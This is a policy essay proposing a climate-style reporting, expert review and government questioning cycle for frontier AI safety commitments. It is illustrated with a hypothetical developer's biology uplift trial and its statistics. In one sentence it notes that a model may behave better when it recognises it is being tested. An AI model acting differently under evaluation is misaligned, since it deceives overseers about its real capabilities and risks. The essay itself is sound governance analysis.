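The UNFCCC guidelines allow governments to combine figures in their climate reports to protect confidential business and military information. AI developers also have to protect information that would help someone cause harm. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous to publish even if no company would lose money from it.

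The notation key C (confidential) could therefore have separate versions for hazardous and commercial information, so that a company could not pass off commercial information as hazardous. Reviewers would see both kinds and state publicly whether the omission affected the conclusion, as METR did with the passages that Anthropic withheld. Several developers already give government safety institutes details of their tests that they do not publish.

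Finding those outsiders is harder, because AI has no roster of trained reviewers and no secretariat to choose among them. Governments might not have to create a new organisation, although LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new ones. The OECD already collects and publishes developers' answers, and it could receive the reports. The Paris declaration names a network of government AI institutes that could make test results more comparable, and this network could also train reviewers and assign them.

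*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give such a network a stronger role: overseeing compulsory audits of models, information security and governance above a certain level of computing power. Either way, the choice of reviewers would be contentious. A UN interim report listed reporting and peer review among the functions of AI governance. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024) responded that reviewers' conflicts of interest needed attention and that countries have very unequal access to qualified people.

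### A worked example: Larkmoor's biology threshold

Suppose a company called Larkmoor has to report on its Seoul commitment to set risk thresholds. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the biological weapons threshold if it raises novices' success rate at certain laboratory tasks by 15 percentage points.

To test its new model, Larkmoor 4, the company recruits 200 people with basic biology training. It gives them harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a dangerous biological agent. Twenty of the 100 people who can use only the internet succeed, compared with 31 of the 100 who can also use the model. The difference is 11 percentage points, up from 4 for the previous model.

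The company fills in two rows, because customers can also connect the model to software that controls laboratory equipment.

| Indicator | Starting point | Current status | Evidence | Notation key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra success among novices using the model (threshold: 15 points) | 4 points (Larkmoor 3) | 11 points (Larkmoor 4) | Trial with 200 people | C, hazardous (list of tasks) |
| The same, with the model connected to laboratory software | None | None | None | NE (not estimated) |

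Larkmoor reports that the model is below its threshold. The reviewers calculate the margin of error, using the usual formula for the difference between two success rates:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 100) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

The 95 per cent range therefore runs from about −1 to 23 points. The trial is too small to rule out either that the model gives no help or that it is well past the threshold.

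The review and the questions that follow might produce these three results:

- **Recommendation:** Larkmoor should report the margin of error and explain why a range that includes 15 supports its conclusion.
- **Encouragement:** Larkmoor should repeat the trial with the model connected to laboratory software.
- **Question from a government:** Larkmoor 4 would have crossed a threshold of 10 points. Why did the company choose 15?

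The recommendation assumes a mandatory rule on uncertainty, like the one for greenhouse gas inventories. Complying with the rule would be easy, but to settle the doubt, Larkmoor would need about 900 people in each group to bring the top of the range below 15, assuming the same success rates. It would be easier to require the stronger safeguards whenever the range includes the threshold.

The encouragement may concern the greater danger, since nobody knows how much the model helps when it can operate the equipment. It is only an encouragement because the invented rules make testing for this optional. South Africa's unexplained fuel gap also drew only an encouragement, for the same reason. The rules for AI should therefore require testing a model with the tools that customers can connect to it.

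Under Paris-style rules, reviewers could not ask why the threshold is 15, but governments could, as Japan did with China's wind and solar target. Larkmoor might give a good reason or refer vaguely to expert advice, and readers could judge the answer.

The climate rule on recalculations would be especially useful here. Suppose Larkmoor raises its threshold to 25 points the following year. Under an equivalent rule, it would have to explain the change and report Larkmoor 4 against both the old and new thresholds. A company could still weaken its threshold, but readers would be able to see whether its latest model would have crossed the old one.

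### From release day to day 90

The timetable starts on the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, including in a preview. Otherwise a developer could postpone its report by continuing to label the model a preview, as Google's policy on technical reports allowed.

| Step | Climate rule | Version for Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Company or government files its report | Every two years | Release day |
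| Secretariat checks for gaps | Draft within 6 weeks, in a simplified review | Day 7 |
| Reviewers send questions | 4 weeks before the review week | Day 14 |
| Company or government answers | 2 weeks | Day 28 |
| Reviewers send a draft report | 2 months after the review week | Day 40 |
| Company or government comments | 1 month | Day 50 |
| Reviewers complete the final report | Within 12 months of starting | Day 60 |
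| Governments send written questions | During one month | By day 75 |
| Company or government answers them | 1 month later | By day 90 |
| Public session | At least 1 month after the answers are due | The next of two sessions a year |

Sixty days is a short time for a review, but not an unreasonable one. METR took 52 days to review one section of a risk report from Anthropic, so a team would probably have to divide a full report among several groups. If twelve developers each filed three reports a year and each review needed five experts, the secretariat would have to fill 180 places a year. That is less than half of what the climate secretariat needs for 67 separate reviews, but the pool of AI specialists without ties to a developer is also much smaller.

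Reporting deadlines should differ in three situations. Developers that publish a model's weights should file early enough for the review to finish before release. For models that a company uses only internally, the deadline should be counted from when employees begin relying on them for their work. A developer that releases nothing should still report every six months, or it could stop reporting by calling each new version an update.

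The early filing rule would be the hardest to get companies to accept. Waiting 60 days to publish weights would reduce a company's lead over its competitors, and might eliminate it if those competitors had not signed up. Companies might agree to no more than a shorter review limited to the most dangerous capabilities.

### What the cycle would catch

Larkmoor's report could fail in each of the five ways that a climate report can.

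| Failure | Table | Expert review | Governments' questions | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing:** Larkmoor files nothing | Exposed by a public list of filings | Nothing to review | Nobody to question | A legal duty or penalty to make the company file |
| **Incomplete:** it omits hacking, which its framework covers | Exposed, if every threshold has a row | Exposed | Sometimes exposed | Usually nothing |
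| **Inconsistent:** it tests against 25 points, not 15 | Exposed, if the row includes both | Exposed | Sometimes exposed | Usually nothing |
| **False:** 37 people succeeded with the model, not 31 | Hidden | Exposed only with the trial records | Usually hidden | Access to records and the model |
| **Inadequate:** 15 points is dangerously high | Visible, but nobody judges it | Reviewers may not judge it | Governments can ask, but not decide | A body with the power to judge |

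A Paris-style cycle would deal well with incomplete and inconsistent reports, which are common and worth catching. Readers now have to search several documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, to find out whether a company tested what it promised to test. With a reporting table, they could find the answer in a single row.

The cycle would fail if reviewers saw only the false report, because the row with 31 successes looks normal. If 37 people actually succeeded, the model raised the success rate by 17 points and crossed the threshold. Reviewers with the trial records could recount the successes, but if Larkmoor had falsified the records too, the reviewers would need to run their own trial or find a witness. The Paris declaration is useful here because governments promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks. In the climate system, staff in a country's statistics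 office have no equivalent way to reach the reviewers.

Outsiders can test a public AI model more easily than they can measure emissions, which can require renting an aircraft. But they can't test a company's internal models or see how often its safeguards fail in ordinary use. Test results aren't conclusive either, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Judging whether 15 points is low enough requires authority as well as evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A Paris-style team could do compliance reviews, but the EU's AI Office or another regulator would have to do adequacy reviews, because a panel of visiting experts has no mandate to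 decide how much risk the public should bear.

Reviewers could still enforce some minimum standards. The EU code of practice requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A reviewer can check whether a company has defined such a level without judging whether it is the right one.

### Sorting the parts

Developers could adopt some parts of the climate system immediately, without agreeing on the size of AI risk. Other parts depend on features of states or emissions that AI companies don't share.

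| Part of the climate system | Use for AI | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of who has filed | As it is | It exposes missing reports at almost no cost |
| Recommendations and encouragements | As they are | Later reviewers can check whether the company acted on them |
| Publication of questions and answers | As it is | Evasive answers stay on record |
| Notation keys | With a small change | C needs separate versions for hazards and trade secrets |
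| Self-chosen indicators | If changed | Reviewers should be able to object to an irrelevant indicator |
| Common tables | If changed | They should record methods and margins of error, not totals |
| Roster and secretariat | If changed | Reviewers need rules on ties to developers |
| Questions from other Parties | If changed | Governments, not rival companies, should ask |
| Ban on judging adequacy | If changed | It works only if a regulator makes the judgement instead |
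| Two-year cycle | Unsuitable | A model may be obsolete before its review |
| Flexibility that reviewers can't question | Unsuitable | Companies would have too much to gain from claiming it |
| Adding up progress for the global stocktake | Unsuitable | Thresholds have no common unit |

Small companies that build frontier models have a weaker case for flexibility than poor governments do. The climate rule protects governments that must report on a whole country whatever their budget. A company chooses to build a frontier model, and if it can pay for the training, it can normally pay for the tests. Companies that only adapt another developer's model could file shorter forms, as long as the rules define who qualifies and companies can't decide for themselves.

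One climate rule worth copying is that a Party must normally undergo an in-country review of its next report if reviewers recommend it. Similarly, an AI review team that could not get clear answers from Larkmoor's documents could require access to its offices and records for the next review. This would put pressure on the company without a fine or a public ranking.

### Respectability for weak pledges

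The most serious objection is that a polite review could make a weak pledge look better than it is. Larkmoor could answer every recommendation, keep its threshold at 15 points and advertise that international experts had reviewed its safety. Few customers would know that the experts were not allowed to say whether that threshold was safe.

Some evidence suggests that people give credit for a document without checking its contents. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a comment on the pledges, complained that people noted that three companies had safety plans and others did not, but almost nobody paid attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them. A review could make this worse by adding an official stamp, or better by giving people a short list of specific faults.

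A weak system might also take the place of a stronger one. After six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, Duball reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers. The administration might have opposed a law anyway, so this doesn't show that the accord prevented one. But a government that prefers not to legislate can defend its position more easily if it can point to a review.

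Defenders of lenient terms reply that strict ones would drive companies away. Canada left Kyoto when staying became expensive, and the Harvard International Review attributes Paris's wide membership to the freedom of choice it gives countries. Voluntary terms also let people cooperate despite disagreeing about the danger. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that a company can promise safeguards for a capability without agreeing that it will arrive soon. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, considered voluntary commitments a better starting point than many people think, but expected stronger measures to be necessary soon.

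Lenient terms have not brought everyone in either, which weakens the reply. The Paris declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the developers that signed it only have to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Google and Meta still did not sign. Most Seoul signatories have not even completed the OECD's questionnaire. Fauchet adds that voluntary limits reward companies that ignore them, so those that most need a review have the least reason to join.

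Whether strict terms drive companies away depends on what they lose by leaving. Kyoto's penalties worked on countries that wanted to sell allowances. An AI developer can drop a pledge with a press release, but it would find it hard to give up its customers in California or the European Union. Some governments also want stricter terms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

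The Paris framework is both gentle and strict. Its reviews are gentle, but its duty to report is legally binding, and most Parties under that duty have met it. If governments copied only the gentle reviews, they would leave out the legal duty that gets most of the reports filed. Lawmakers in large markets could require developers to file the tables truthfully, with penalties for refusing or lying. California already penalises some false statements about catastrophic risk. Reviewers could then remain gentle about everything else, and companies would have less to fear from admitting that they had not yet run a test.

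Larkmoor could still advertise its review if it had a legal duty to file, but plain wording in the review would make this less likely to mislead people. Every review could open with a sentence stating that the experts had not assessed whether the company's thresholds were safe, and companies that mentioned the review in public could be required to include that sentence. The reviewers should also avoid general verdicts such as "making progress", which South Africa received.

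Governments would still need other measures. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded from their experiment that climate negotiators should develop agreements with a different design as well as implement the Paris Agreement. For AI, the table and the review could give regulators organised evidence, and regulators could decide what to do when a developer's threshold is too high.
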